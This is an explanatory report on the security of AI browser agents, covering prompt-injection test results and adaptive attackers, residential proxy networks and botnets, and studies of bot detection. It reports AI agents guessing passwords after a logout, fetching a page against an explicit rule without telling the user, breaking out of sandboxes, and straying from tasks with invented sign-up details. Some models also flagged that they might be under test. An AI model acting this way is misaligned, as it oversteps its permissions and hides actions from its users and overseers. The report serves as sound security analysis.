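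The newest full results for browser use come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. In each of 110 scenarios, an attacker had ten attempts to make the agent follow an injected instruction, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. The table compares this test with others.

| Test | What counted as a success | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
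|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Anthropic's announcement gives no exact rule | Not stated | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5, November 2025 | An attack worked, counting only attacks the model encountered | Yes, over 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, July 2026 | A program confirmed that the injection worked | Anthropic calls the test adaptive, with 10 attempts per scenario | 3.7% without safeguards, 0% with the strongest ones |
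| Claude Fable 5.1 in a browser, September 2026 | A program confirmed that the injection worked | No, the attacks came from tests on an older model | 2.64% without safeguards, 0% with the strongest ones |

The strongest safeguards in the 2026 tests scan incoming pages for likely injections and check each action before it runs. None of the 1,100 attempted attacks succeeded, which is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. A common statistical rule, three divided by the number of attempts, puts the plausible upper limit at about 0.3%. That rule assumes the attempts are independent. If only the 110 separate scenarios are counted, the limit is closer to 3%.

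A user who chooses the newest model may get an older, weaker one when an attack arrives, because Anthropic's software hands some requests, such as those that look like hacking, to an older model. In the test of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% of the attempts, but 20 of the 29 successful attacks happened in those attempts. Roughly one in six of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. In July, Anthropic had measured a 31.5% success rate against Opus 4.8 on an earlier version of the test. Anthropic checked the 29 successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

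Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The best available figures for comparing companies come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several AI developers. Its attacks come from public competitions and are designed to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. The attacks are fixed, so they can't adapt to the model being tested. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools and working on a graphical desktop, but there is no separate category for browsers.

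In the September version, with 1,804 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The July version used fewer attacks and scenarios, so its results can't be compared directly with September's. Its rates were 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

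These comparisons appear in Anthropic's own reports, and Anthropic helped build the benchmark, although Gray Swan ran the September tests. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had some, which makes the gap more impressive. However, Anthropic left out models that the competitors had targeted directly, including some of its own older ones, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

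GPT-5.6 showed a similar weakness in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks came directly through the chat, but higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, as they would for a browser agent. OpenAI has described prompt injection as an open challenge for the agent in its Atlas browser. According to ITPro, analysts at the research firm Gartner advised companies to ban AI browsers.

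A fixed set of attacks probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. In Anthropic's September report, an older version of Shade had a success rate of 2.68% against Claude Opus 5, and a stronger version that had trained for longer reached 90.93%. Scanning for injections reduced the stronger version's rate to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

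Those were coding tasks, and Shade had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts would make detection more likely. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as an everyday risk, but an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account, where the victim can't detect the attempts.

### From one encounter to two hundred

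Attacks that rarely succeed can still add up to a high risk if an agent meets many of them. If each of 200 attacks independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

An agent may visit many pages for each attack it encounters. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack (an invented figure), an agent would have to read two million pages to encounter 200 attacks. An agent that reads email every morning could encounter them faster, because anyone who knows the address can send it a message.

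Treating attempts as independent is also a simplification, because some attacks work well in some situations and hardly ever in others. In the September browser test, the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 came from only 10 of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one.

Other tests with repeated attacks show the same clustering. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop come from VentureBeat. The third column gives the formula's result for the single-attempt rate.

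| Model | One attempt | More attempts, if independent | More attempts, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% after 10, 99% after 100 | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% after 15 | 20.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | Nearly 100% after 200 | 78.6% after 200 |

The formula overestimates the risk in every case, and the error grows with the number of attempts. For an individual user, 87% is therefore probably too high if the 200 attacks resemble one another, but it could be too low if attackers learn from their failures.

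Clustering changes who gets hurt and when, but it doesn't reduce the average number of successful attacks. At a 1% success rate, 200 encounters produce two successes on average, whether or not they are independent. Many people use the same few models, so an attack that works on one person's agent will probably work on thousands of others until the developer blocks it.

### Mistakes without an attacker

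An agent can also do harm while working on the task its user gave it. For example, an agent that misreads a date can use a kept login and a saved card to buy a non-refundable seat for the wrong day, without stopping to ask for payment details.

Agents also sometimes get around an obstacle that should have stopped them. Anthropic's July report describes an early version of Claude Opus 5 that was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation. It tried guessing common passwords and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. If an agent did this at the traveller's bank, the bank might lock the account or treat the guesses as an attempted break-in.

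In another case, Opus 5 had instructions not to fetch web pages through the command line. When the approved tool couldn't open a page, the model reasoned its way around the rule, fetched the page anyway and didn't tell the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That rate is low, but an agent produces a response for every step of every task, so a heavily used agent could still make such attempts.

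At least some of this behaviour comes from training. While developing Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some of its practice environments for computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. The model then started guessing them in other computer-use environments too. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

Newer models do this less in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment). Claude Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In most of the scenarios, the model could succeed only by breaking out of the sandbox, so these rates are much higher than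 a user should expect on ordinary tasks.

The improvement is large, but Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also flagged that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. These cases came from tests and from use inside the company, where staff were monitoring the models, and none involved a customer losing money.

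### What a proxy operator can see

An agent that uses a residential proxy sends its traffic through a company its user may know little about, and then through a stranger's device. Almost all websites that handle accounts use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the site. The browser asks the proxy to connect it to the airline, then sets up the encryption with the airline through that connection. The proxy passes the data along without having the key, so the proxy company can't see the traveller's password, session cookie or messages, or which pages of the site the agent opens.

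The operator can still see which sites the agent connects to, when, and how much data it exchanges with them. It also knows who is paying and which address the customer connects from. Over a few weeks, this could reveal where the customer banks, which clinic they use and when their agent is active. Whoever controls the exit node can usually see the site names too, but not who the customer is.

The few sites that still use plain HTTP don't encrypt traffic, so whoever runs the proxy or controls the exit node can read everything and alter the page on its way to the agent, including by adding a prompt injection. The proxy operator can also read HTTPS traffic if the customer installs a security certificate that lets the proxy pose as other websites. Without that certificate, the browser shows a full-page warning when someone tries this. The warning is useless if the agent clicks through it, and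 Chaikin and Sahib argue that an agent should never do so automatically.

A company that supplies both the cloud browser and the home address can technically access the pages and session cookies, because the browser runs on the company's computers and has to decrypt each page there before the agent can use it. The user has to rely on the company's promises and security practices to keep them private.

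## Where do the home addresses come from, and who bears the cost?

Every home internet address a proxy company sells belongs to somebody's broadband or mobile connection. To offer addresses in thousands of cities, the company needs its software on a very large number of household devices. Some owners install the software for money, some accept it through a prompt in a game, and some buy a television box that already contains it.

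### From the customer to the household

Huang, Zhao and colleagues studied this supply chain by running their own exit nodes (*Shining Light into the Tunnel*, 2024). When the proxy software starts, the company's servers check whether the device has a home or mobile address. If it does, the software opens an encrypted connection to the company's gateway and keeps it open. A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the home network, but it allows this one because it starts inside.

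Suppose the traveller's agent runs in a cloud browser whose operator buys home addresses. The operator can ask for an address in a particular country or city. The gateway picks a household's device there as the exit node and sends it the agent's request over the open connection, and the device connects to the airline. Some gateways keep a customer on one exit node for only five or ten minutes, so a longer errand may finish through a different household's connection.

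Some proxy sellers are resellers, which buy access to a large network and sell it under their own brand. Proxyway (2026), which tests proxy services, identified more than 50 sellers founded in 2025, most of which either resold another company's network or ran banks of mobile SIM cards. So even an operator who chooses a seller carefully may not know how the households joined the underlying network.

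Households receive little of what customers pay to use their connections. Huang and colleagues recorded that PacketStream paid the owner of an exit node $0.10 per gigabyte and charged customers $1, while IPRoyal paid owners $0.20 and raised its customer price from $0.80 to $7 during 2023. If IPRoyal's payments to owners stayed the same, their share fell from 25% to about 3%. If changing a flight used 50 megabytes, a household would earn half a cent at PacketStream's rate. Customer prices have since fallen, by up to 75% in three years according to Proxyway.

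### Apps that pay for spare bandwidth

PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain recruit people directly. Users install an app, leave it running and earn money for "sharing" their internet connection. Huang and colleagues found that the shared bandwidth was used only to relay residential proxy traffic. A Honeygain user who shared five gigabytes and stayed connected for four hours each day could earn $46 a month.

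Consent is clearest with apps that reward users for sharing bandwidth, because users choose them for that purpose, but they may not understand what sharing involves. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) reports a US survey by the consumer security company Gen, in which 17.2% of respondents used such an app but only 8.8% correctly identified how residential proxies work. Even if everyone who answered correctly used one of these apps, nearly half of the apps' users would have got it wrong. After the researchers explained the practice, 76.5% of respondents said it would concern them.

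The person who installs the app also agrees on behalf of everyone else in the house. A flatmate who has never heard of Honeygain uses the same internet address, so any damage to that address's reputation affects them too.

### Code inside other apps

Many more people get proxy software inside an app they installed for another reason. A proxy company pays developers to include its software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, in their apps. With that income, a developer can offer a game without advertisements.

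The security firm Spur unpacked 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions, searched the files for known proxy code, and found it in 2,058 of them, about a third, including clocks, solitaire games and a fish tank (Sutter, 2026, *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*). Publishers using the name of Bright Data, one of the largest proxy companies, accounted for 367 of these apps. Sutter suspects that many of those 367 exist mainly to run the proxy code.

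The apps Sutter examined ask for permission only once, and the proxy can keep running after the viewer closes the app. A Pac-Man game for Samsung televisions gave viewers a real choice between watching advertisements and letting Bright Data use their connection. Bright Data argues that consent separates a legitimate network from a nefarious one. But viewers can only judge how annoying the advertisements are, because they can't see what strangers do with the connection. Massive, another proxy company, conceded to Spur that owners have no practical way to check how their connection is being used, and said this was partly by design.

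Researchers at the Norwegian security firm mnemonic gained full control of a Samsung television to examine the Pac-Man game more closely. The game's Bright Data code was switched off, but the developer, Play.Works, could switch it on from its own server, as it had for a football version of the number game 2048. The football game showed the consent screen as promised, though the researchers point out that a child might press "accept" just to get back to the game.

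Samsung had received about 20 lines of code to review, which loaded the real game from Play.Works. The developer could change the game, or activate the proxy, after Samsung had approved it. Play.Works says its games are in more than 400 million homes, and mnemonic warns that one change could turn all of them into exit nodes. That estimate seems too high, since somebody in each home would still have to accept, but even a small fraction of those homes would make a very large network.

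In July 2026, LG said it planned to suspend apps with proxy code, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). Samsung followed in August. It had stopped accepting new apps with this code and was working to remove existing ones, according to Jacobs in *Samsung is cracking down on TV apps*. Both companies will find these bans hard to enforce against apps that load the code later.

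Similar code has persisted for years on Android phones. In *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*, Clark, Guan and Liao (2026) rechecked 1,508 apps from their collection of known proxy software. Most had disappeared from the app store they checked. Of the 212 they could still analyse, their classifier identified proxy code from the original company in about two thirds. The collection began with earlier work by Xianghang Mi and colleagues, who found that consent screens were often misleading or missing.

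### Malware installed before sale

In November 2026 Google announced that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had built a backdoor into more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* explains how it worked. After the owner first switched the box on, a program in its built-in software contacted Videostrong's servers and then downloaded further programs from companies and criminals who paid for access. Some of these programs committed advertising fraud, and others turned the box into an exit node. If the owner deleted the original program, the box reinstalled it at the next restart.

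Plume's *Industry Takedown of Botnet* (2026), a statement from one of Google's partners, says owners received no request, no notice and no way to opt out. In July, Google had advised people to check that a television box was certified, but that would not necessarily have helped. Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices* reports that Videostrong's boxes were certified. The company had passed Google's tests by loading the malicious code only after the first start-up. Google says it has since changed its review process.

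Krebs on Security identifies one of the programs on these boxes as AppSalt, also known as Honeygain, made by Oxylabs, a Lithuanian proxy company that presents itself as one of the responsible businesses in the trade. Oxylabs replied that its system uses a device only after receiving a signal of the owner's consent, and that the developer had faked those signals. Oxylabs had a signed contract with the supplier, and its staff had seen the consent screen. It has suspended the supplier, which it says provided less than 1% of its addresses.

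Oxylabs may well have been deceived, but the case exposes a weakness in what the industry calls consent. The proxy company relies on a message from an app as evidence that a user agreed, and the app's developer earns money when the message reports consent. Audits can catch a developer whose consent screen is missing, but in this case the auditors saw a proper screen, while the software on people's boxes sent the message without showing it. Less than 1% of a pool of three million addresses could still be nearly 30,000 homes.

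### The takedowns of 2026

Google acted against three of these networks in 2026, with different partners each time. The first was IPIDEA, run by a Chinese company that also controlled seemingly independent brands such as 922 Proxy and 360 Proxy. In January Google went to court to take down the domains that controlled the devices, and had Android's built-in protection remove apps containing IPIDEA's code, of which it had found more than 600. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) quotes Google as saying that over 550 hacking groups used addresses it tracked as IPIDEA exit nodes in a single week that month. They included groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

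On 2 July Google and the FBI acted against NetNut, which was owned by Alarum Technologies, a publicly traded Israeli company. The FBI said it had worked with industry partners to seize hundreds of NetNut's domains, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Researchers had linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet (a group of compromised devices under remote control) made up mostly of television boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) puts the network at 2 million devices or more. In one week of June, Google saw 316 separate clusters of malicious activity use suspected NetNut exit nodes. Before the seizure, Alarum had disputed that NetNut was a botnet.

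These counts are good evidence that serious attackers rely on residential proxies. They don't measure what share of the traffic was malicious, because one group might send a few requests and another might send millions. The networks also share devices, so a group that Google saw at an IPIDEA address may have bought access from another brand.

NetNut had marketed its addresses specifically to people who run AI web agents. It told them that agents without proxies would run into blocks. It also said that its proxies were legally sourced and that its residential addresses came directly from internet providers, not from a peer-to-peer network. Google's account of software on household televisions and streaming boxes is very hard to reconcile with those claims about sourcing. An operator who believed the marketing could have unknowingly sent a customer's agent through a stranger's compromised device.

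The third action, against Videostrong's XCPE botnet, came in November. Google took legal action against the control servers and banned Videostrong from making certified devices. Because the companies and criminals who had paid Videostrong also spread their software in other ways, Google expected this to cut off at least 10 million more compromised devices, though not all of those were necessarily proxies.

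The effects of these takedowns may not last. After the IPIDEA takedown, Google found that operators who lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors, becoming resellers. Some customers also moved to other providers. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told Krebs on Security that NetNut had gained significant popularity once IPIDEA was gone. Proxyway counted more than 15 brands still in business that may have belonged to the same group as IPIDEA.

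Software also stays on people's devices after a seizure. In September, more than two months after the FBI's action, Corrons and Rubín still counted about 474,000 active Windows users with NetNut's software. It may have been idle on many of those computers, but anyone who can bring its control servers back could use it.

### What it costs the household

When a website is attacked through an exit node, it records the household's address. If the site blocks that address, the family loses access too. Google warns that people whose devices join these networks may have their ordinary traffic flagged as suspicious, or blocked by their service providers. They would have little reason to suspect that a free solitaire game on their television had caused a failed login at the bank.

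A single home connection can carry a lot of abuse. One exit node run by Huang and colleagues relayed 78,405 connections to a login system of the US telecoms company AT&T on a single day in November 2022. Across all their nodes, they found 549,000 different spam messages addressed to 2.29 million recipients.

An exit node can also expose other devices in the home. It is on the same local network as the family's printer, cameras and backup drive, behind the router that normally keeps outsiders away from them. If the proxy company allows it, a customer can connect through the exit node to one of those devices instead of a public website.

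Attackers built the Kimwolf botnet by going through IPIDEA's proxy connections into people's home networks, where they looked for poorly protected Android devices and infected them. The botnet grew to more than 2 million devices, according to Hackread's *Millions of Android Powered TVs and Streaming Devices Infected by Kimwolf Botnet*, and its operators used it to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. A household that accepted a proxy on one device could therefore end up with malware on another.

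Proxy companies can prevent this by refusing connections to local addresses. Dozens did so after Synthient published its research on Kimwolf in January, although resellers were slower. Spur found a list of forbidden local addresses in Bright Data's television code, but no comparable list in the samples from Massive and Honeygain. Oxylabs replied that it blocks such connections in its software and on its servers, and that outside testers have checked this. Sutter objects that the protection is a rule the company sets, and that the television's owner can't inspect it.

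Attackers were still trying in May. Synthient found that the port used by Android's debugging tool, which Kimwolf's successors also exploit, was the third most common destination port in Popa's traffic, after the two that ordinary websites use.

Synthient advises owners of infected Videostrong boxes to throw them away and change their Wi-Fi passwords. Neither the proxy company nor its customers pay to replace the boxes.

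### Why nobody knows how large the pools are

Researchers can't list a network's exit nodes directly, because the gateway hides them. Huang and colleagues instead became customers of PacketStream and IPRoyal, sent 58.5 million requests through the proxies to web servers they controlled, and recorded the address each request came from. They found 2.12 million addresses in 213 countries and regions. Mi and colleagues had used the same method in 2017 to find more than 6 million addresses across five services.

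However, the number of addresses can be higher or lower than the number of devices. Many broadband companies change their customers' addresses from time to time. If 100,000 devices each received a new address every day, a researcher could record 3 million addresses in a month. Mobile carriers often put many customers behind one address, which can make the count too low. Only 12% of the addresses that Huang and colleagues found had appeared in three earlier collections, which suggests that these lists go out of date quickly.

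Because of resale, the same television may appear in the pools of several brands, so adding up the pool sizes they advertise would count it more than once. Synthient saw devices in the Popa botnet carrying traffic for both IPIDEA and NetNut. The available figures also measure different things, as the table shows.

| Network | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA | 6.1 million | Addresses updated daily, according to its own advertising |
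| NetNut (Popa) | At least 2 million | Devices, as estimated by Google in July 2026 |
| NetNut | About 474,000 | Active Windows users with its software, in Gen's September 2026 data |
| Bright Data | About 9.5 million | Exit nodes worldwide in July 2026, as estimated by Spur |
| Bright Data | About 1.47 million | Active Windows users with its software, in Gen's September 2026 data |
| IPRoyal | 1.92 million | Different addresses that Huang and colleagues saw |

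IPIDEA's figure comes from The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts IPIDEA* (2026). The two figures for Bright Data are compatible because Gen counted only separate applications on Windows computers that its own products protect, leaving out phones, televisions and proxy code hidden inside other programs. Google's device estimate for NetNut is probably the most useful for judging how many households a takedown affects, but Google says such estimates are extremely challenging to make.

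### Are AI agents driving the demand?

In July 2026 Oxylabs (2026) announced a $130 million investment from the private equity firm Warburg Pincus that valued the company at about $3.6 billion. Its chief executive predicted that AI agents would browse the web far more than people ever have. In October Oxylabs and Honeygain became part of a new group called Source. *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands* (Amir, 2026) reports Source's claim that AI agents have quadrupled demand.

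Proxyway's market survey supports a weaker version of the claim. It found that major proxy companies were growing by 50% or more a year, largely because of AI, and that AI companies had become the largest customer group for some of them. At 50% a year, total demand would take almost three and a half years to quadruple. Source may be growing faster than that, but it has an obvious interest in making the claim. "AI" in this market also covers much more than agents that do tasks such as changing flights.

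Most proxy traffic may be bulk scraping, which means copying large numbers of pages or videos, for example to train a model or fill a database. An agent running an errand uses far less data. If a scraper collects a million pages of two megabytes each, it moves as much data as 40,000 flight changes at 50 megabytes each. Errands could therefore become very common and still make up a small part of proxy traffic. Fayolle and colleagues observed Browser Use and Skyvern using household addresses, but none of these sources measures how much traffic such agents account for.

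Synthient doubts that AI explains most of the demand for home internet addresses. In *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?*, it accuses proxy companies of "AI washing", or advertising AI to distract from what their customers do. Synthient collects data on where traffic goes when it leaves proxy software, and concludes that most of the traffic it observed still serves abuse of banks, advertising networks and online shops.

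The evidence for this is less direct than the conclusion suggests. Synthient mainly analysed Popa, a botnet popular with criminals, so a network with stricter customer checks could look quite different. Video and media sites made up 41.0% of the targeted domains. Synthient has only moderate confidence that much of this traffic was a mixture of scraping, automated activity and attempts to break into accounts with stolen passwords. If some of the scraping was for AI training, Synthient is counting as abuse some of the AI demand that the proxy companies describe. Advertising sites made up another 9.3%, and Synthient is more certain that most of the traffic to them was fraud. Synthient also sells tools for detecting proxies, so it has a commercial interest of its own.

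Researchers at mnemonic ran an exit node on Bright Data, a more carefully managed network, and logged the names of the sites it connected to. Most of the traffic seemed to be scraping for the ready-made datasets that Bright Data sells, with many requests to LinkedIn and online shops. Requests to a library of online books suggested that someone might be collecting AI training data. The researchers saw only a tiny part of the network, and encryption hid what anyone did on the sites.

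Huang and colleagues also judged most of the traffic they captured to be suspicious, though they collected it in 2022, before browser agents were on sale. They argued that ordinary people wouldn't use residential proxies for privacy, because a virtual private network cost $6 a month with no data limit, while IPRoyal charged $7 per gigabyte. The price difference does make ordinary private browsing unlikely, but it doesn't show that the remaining customers are criminals, since a company checking its competitors' prices might also pay that much.

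The mix of traffic can also change quickly. In February, Synthient's data from IPIDEA showed mostly advertising fraud, attacks on home networks and attempts to get into email accounts. This was very different from Popa's traffic in May. Synthient attributes such differences to individual high-paying customers. One large AI company could shift a network's traffic in the same way, and the households carrying it would have no way to notice.

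## Do an agent's address, connection and browser give it away?

A residential proxy changes the internet address that a website receives, but the site also receives details of how the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection and, once the page has loaded, details of the browser itself. In early 2026 Fayolle and colleagues combined all three kinds of evidence and correctly classified 99.3% of test visits as coming from an agent, a scripted browser or a person. However, two of the agents they recognised had got past every defence on the researchers' websites.

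### What each kind of evidence can show

A site sees a visitor's IP address before it sends anything back. It can look up the network the address belongs to and buy labels for individual addresses, such as "hosting" or "abusive", from reputation services. The address doesn't reveal what software the visitor is using, so the site can't use it to tell a person from an agent running in the same home.

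A site can also check a visitor's TLS fingerprint. TLS is the encryption behind HTTPS, and a visitor's software starts it with an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The list varies between programs, and a tool called JA4 condenses it into a short code that a site can compare with the codes of known programs. This usually exposes a simple download script that claims to be Chrome, but not an agent that drives a real copy of Chrome, because Chrome opens the connection the same way whether a person or an agent is controlling it. A single browser can also produce several codes, depending on its version and whether it is resuming an earlier connection.

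A site can fingerprint a browser only if the visitor loads a page and runs its scripts. These can read the screen size, fonts, number of processor cores, software versions and which permissions the browser supports. Cloud agents often run on identical virtual computers, so the same unusual values recur. In the study, ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other visitor had, and it reported 13 processor cores.

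### Ten websites and six agents

Fayolle and colleagues built ten honeysites, websites that record how visitors behave. Each was a small page about clocks, and nine had defences. To complete a visit, an agent had to submit a short form with a code that changed each time, which showed that it was working with the live page.

The six agents were OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Crawl4AI mainly extracts content, so it only had to read the code. Three download tools, three scripted browsers and the researchers also visited the sites. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026 the team started 1,449 visits, of which 1,383 produced usable records.

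Seven honeysites had a single defence each:

- a robots.txt file, which asks bots to stay away but can't stop them
- a filter on the name a visitor's software declares
- Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle
- a visible CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo
- Anubis, which makes the visitor's browser do a small calculation
- Turnstile, Cloudflare's mostly silent check of the browser
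- Cloudflare's free bot defence, together with its blocker for AI crawlers

The other two both used the robots.txt file and the name filter. One added Prosopo and Anubis, and the other added the two Cloudflare products.

| Agent and set-up | What stopped it |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, local, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 | Nothing |
| Claude for Chrome, local, with Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing |
| Claude for Chrome, local, with Opus 4.5 | Prosopo, and the combination that includes it |
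| Browser Use, local | Prosopo, and the combination that includes it |
| ChatGPT Agent, cloud | Turnstile, and the Cloudflare combination |
| Skyvern, cloud | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, and the combination that includes Prosopo |
| Crawl4AI, ordinary mode | Prosopo, Cloudflare's free defence, and both combinations |

Prosopo's CAPTCHA stopped more agents than any other single defence. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT Agent solved it by clicking the verification button directly. Browser Use sometimes found the right button but failed to click it.

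Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts, and the researchers counted these refusals as blocks. The results therefore don't always measure whether an agent could have got through. When an agent failed, the researchers also tried a prompt that allowed it to use outside CAPTCHA solvers or disguise itself, but this didn't improve the overall success rate.

Blocked agents sometimes strayed from their task. Skyvern repeatedly reloaded the CAPTCHA page and in some cases tried to open an account with Prosopo using invented details. ChatGPT Agent, stuck at Turnstile, visited some of the other honeysites and clicked buttons there.

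All the Claude models in this test date from 2025, so a newer agent would probably click more reliably. The agents that passed everything had the advantage of running in ordinary Chrome on the researchers' laptops, behind a university address that Cloudflare's free defence didn't treat as suspicious.

### How much each layer gave away

When run in the cloud, Browser Use and Skyvern connected from dozens of networks and used almost no hosting addresses, apparently because they went through residential proxies. ChatGPT Agent connected mostly from hosting addresses. The reputation service that Fayolle and colleagues used also flagged 14% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as abusive, compared with 2% of Browser Use's and none of Skyvern's. A site that relied on these labels would have trusted Browser Use and Skyvern more than ChatGPT Agent, even though ChatGPT Agent openly identified itself.

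The researchers measured how much each layer revealed by training a classifier on 80% of the visits and testing it on the rest, then averaging the results over ten random splits. The classifier had to name the particular tool, so 45% accuracy is a better result than it would be if the classifier only had to tell bots from humans.

| Evidence | Accuracy | What the classifier confused |
|---|---|---|
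| Address | 0.596 | Local agents, which shared the researchers' network |
| TLS fingerprint | 0.454 | Local agents, which connected much as an ordinary Chrome does |
| Address and TLS | 0.806 | Local agents again, but no cloud agents |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.931 | Browser Use's ordinary and stealth modes in the cloud |
| All layers | 0.993 | Almost nothing |

Address and TLS evidence work better together because they separate different groups. ChatGPT Agent's TLS code was unique in the study, so the classifier recognised it from that alone. Claude for Chrome uses its user's existing browser and shared cookies with the researchers' own visits, so the site had to look at finer details of the browser to tell the agent's visits from theirs.

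### Why a recognised agent can still get in

The 99.3% figure comes from running a classifier on the records, and no honeysite used that classifier to decide which visitors to admit. The sites ran standard products with default settings. Many of those products look for a known bad address or a failed test, and an agent can be easy to identify even when it has neither.

ChatGPT Agent, the clearest case, had a unique TLS code and screen size, and it signed its requests to prove who had sent them. It still passed every defence except Turnstile. Turnstile never explicitly refused it, but the page stayed in a verification state until the agent gave up or tried something else.

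A site can check the address and TLS code before it sends a page, but it gets the browser fingerprint, which is much more accurate, only after the page has loaded. By then a scraper already has the page's text, but the site can still stop a booking because the agent has several forms left to complete.

The airline may also decide to let the agent in. Fayolle and colleagues point out that a site might welcome an agent that books a train ticket but want to keep other bots out. Blocking is riskier when the evidence also fits human customers. If the airline refused everyone with Claude for Chrome's TLS code, it would also refuse many people using Chrome.

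### Why stealth modes can backfire

Some agents have a "stealth" mode that changes the details a website can read about the browser. The same detail can appear in several places, and the mode may not change it in all of them. A script on the page might then find a different version of Chrome from the one named in the browser's request. Hardly any real customer's browser has this mismatch, so it stands out more than the original detail would have.

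This happened with Crawl4AI. Its stealth mode reported an old browser version, gave a made-up referring website, and set one permission to a value that isn't in the web standard. It failed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, both of which Crawl4AI passed in its ordinary mode, but it got past Cloudflare's free defence, which had stopped the ordinary mode.

Browser Use's stealth mode also did worse than its ordinary cloud mode, but apparently because of its network addresses. It connected from only three networks, and the reputation service labelled 98% of its addresses as hosting and as abusive. Fayolle and colleagues don't know whether the company intended this. They found no notable difference between the two modes' browser fingerprints, so contradictory details can't explain much of the gap.

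The finding that stealth backfires is therefore based on two products, and contradictions explain it well for only one of them. It is good evidence that a careless disguise can be worse than none, but not that every disguise fails. Outside a laboratory, a site would have no record of the visitors whose disguise worked.

### How far to trust the 99%

All 40 human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux laptops, which poorly represent an airline's customers. Each test set would have contained only about eight of these visits. Even if the classifier never mistook any of the 40 for an agent, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 7.5%, using the rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. The visits also weren't independent, because they shared the same two machines.

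The classifier may have learned some quirks of the lab setup. A screen size of 2560 by 1440 pixels best distinguished the human visits, while 1920 by 1080 best distinguished visits by OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which ran on the same laptops. That difference could reflect which monitor someone had plugged in, and real customers use both sizes. Skyvern stood out partly because it was the only visitor using Microsoft Edge, which wouldn't help an airline pick it out among thousands of customers on Edge.

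The classifier was also tested on the same tools it had learned from, using different visits from the same month. It had no examples of unfamiliar agents and no category for them. The researchers also ran it on four months of uninvited traffic to their sites and found no clear match with any of the agents, but most of that traffic came from crawlers and scanners that didn't run scripts.

Several tools changed noticeably during the four months of the study, so a site would have to keep collecting new fingerprints to keep identifying them accurately. Two broad findings are more likely to last than the exact score. A cloud agent is easier to recognise than one in its user's own browser, and browser details reveal more than the address does.

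### A second study gets different numbers

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on a seven-page website: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and three that used computer-use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent completed 30 runs. A classifier had to distinguish ten kinds of visitor: the six agents, three traditional crawlers and humans, represented by 30 volunteers.

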